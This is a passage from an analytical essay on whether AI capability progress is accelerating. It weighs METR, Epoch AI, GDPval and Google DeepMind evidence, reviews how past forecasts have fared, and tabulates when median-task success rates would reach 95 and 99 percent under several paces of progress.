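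METR's explanation for the acceleration bears directly on the reasons the MIT study gives for expecting a slowdown. Chan and Huamani reported that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The researchers guess that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without that help it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration in the next year.

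Anthropic's computing power was still growing, so this doesn't refute the argument about computing power. But it shows that a developer can progress faster without buying computing power any faster than before. The old pace is now hard to defend as an upper bound for well-specified tasks.

### Work that is harder to check

Epoch AI had already suggested that acceleration may be confined to certain subjects. The three measures on which it found faster progress consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and companies can train models by trial and error. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not specifically trained models for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, which is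 too little to reliably detect a change of pace.

By contrast, results on office work suggest that progress is speeding up. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks graded by experts, GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5 percent against professionals. GPT-5, released 15 months later, had a win rate of 39.0 percent, and GPT-5.2, released four months after that, had 70.9 percent. In log-odds, the win rate rose by 1.5 between the first two models, or 1.2 a year, and by 1.3 between the last two, or 4 a year, which is more than three times as fast.

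Three models are weak evidence of a trend, and OpenAI, which built the test, could have trained GPT-5.2 for this kind of work. But experts judged these documents and spreadsheets by eye, much as participants judged answers in the MIT survey, so faster progress may not be limited to tasks with checkable answers. Scores on the Remote Labor Index also rose quickly, though partly because the newest models had more tools and larger budgets.

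### Google's two accounts

Google DeepMind has given less consistent evidence. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and the company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

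In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI helping scientists design, train and debug the next models.

Both statements can be true. Research tends to get harder as the easier improvements run out, and AI could help a great deal while only making up for that. Progress would then stay steady, with AI as a major reason. Kavukcuoglu also linked the help from AI to a faster release schedule, but more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. If a company splits a year's improvement into four releases instead of two, each model is a smaller step. Epoch AI adjusted for this in its analysis, because frequent releases can make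 progress look faster than it is.

An October report based on internal measurements is better evidence about pace than a remark in an interview. Google's experience is therefore a reason not to assume that every developer has doubled its speed, and it fits METR's lower estimate for all developers together.

### How past forecasts have done

Most people who forecast AI progress over the past two years underestimated it. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard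 mathematics problems, would be 32 percent by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September.

Forecasts of AI's effect on research have also been too low. According to Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

The slowdown predicted in the MIT study is therefore the kind of forecast that has recently had a poor record. That is a reason to give it less weight, but two things limit how much. Many of the missed forecasts probably failed for the same reason, because reasoning models and AI-assisted research surprised forecasters at about the same time. Counting them as dozens of separate failures would exaggerate how badly forecasters understand AI. The most striking miss was also in mathematics, where training on checkable answers works best, so it may be weaker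 evidence about other text-based work.

Underestimating progress also causes a smaller error in forecasts of a success rate than in forecasts of most other measures. A forecast of 93 percent can be too low by at most seven points, whereas revenue or task length can exceed a forecast by a factor of ten.

### What a change of pace would do

The July equation puts the success rate on the median task at 70.8 percent in October 2025, when METR's comparison begins. Reaching 95 percent means raising the log-odds from 0.88 to 2.94, an increase of 2.06. That would take five years at 0.411 a year, or two and a half years at twice that pace.

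| Pace since October 2025 | Success rate, January 2030 | Reaches 95% | Reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the old pace | 85.3% | late 2035 | late 2043 |
| Unchanged | 93.3% | late 2030 | late 2034 |
| 1.4 times (METR, all developers) | 96.5% | spring 2029 | early 2032 |
| 2 times (METR, Anthropic) | 98.8% | spring 2028 | spring 2030 |
| 3 times (top of METR's range) | 99.8% | mid-2027 | late 2028 |

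Each row assumes a constant pace from October 2025 on. The actual path could combine the rows. For example, AI's help could double the pace for two years, and the cost of computing power could then halve it.

The main forecast holds up against most of this. Even if progress continues at half the old pace, the median task ends up only three points below the published range for 2030. Readers can therefore judge whether models will usually write acceptable answers by then without settling the argument about acceleration.

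The date for near-perfect answers varies far more, with 15 years between the slowest row and the fastest, and it matters more for employment. In the earlier example of what checking costs, the firm stops checking answers at a success rate of about 98.9 percent. The median task reaches that rate in mid-2034 at the old pace and in early 2030 at double that pace. The length of the study's "limited but potentially valuable window of several years" for workers and governments to adapt therefore depends on which row turns out to be right.

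### Testing the trend on current models

The newest models in the July version date from August 2025, so its grades don't cover the period in which METR found the acceleration. Predictions for models released since then already differ noticeably depending on whether the pace has increased. A frontier model released at the start of December 2026 should have a success rate of about 80 percent on the median task if the old pace continued, 83 percent at 1.4 times that pace and 86 percent at double.

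The survey could fairly easily distinguish the highest of these from the lowest. Each of its 41 models received about 1,500 grades on average, and that many would measure a new model's success rate to within about two percentage points either way, enough to distinguish 80 percent from 86. Distinguishing 80 from 83 would take several new models, because any one model might be better or worse than is typical for its date.

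The researchers would need to have participants grade some of the older models again at the same time. People used to good AI writing may have become stricter since 2025, and a drop in the grades of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 would show by how much. The existing plan has room for this, since the July version covers only what Mertens and colleagues call the first wave of data collection, which left almost 4,900 tasks in the pool ungraded.
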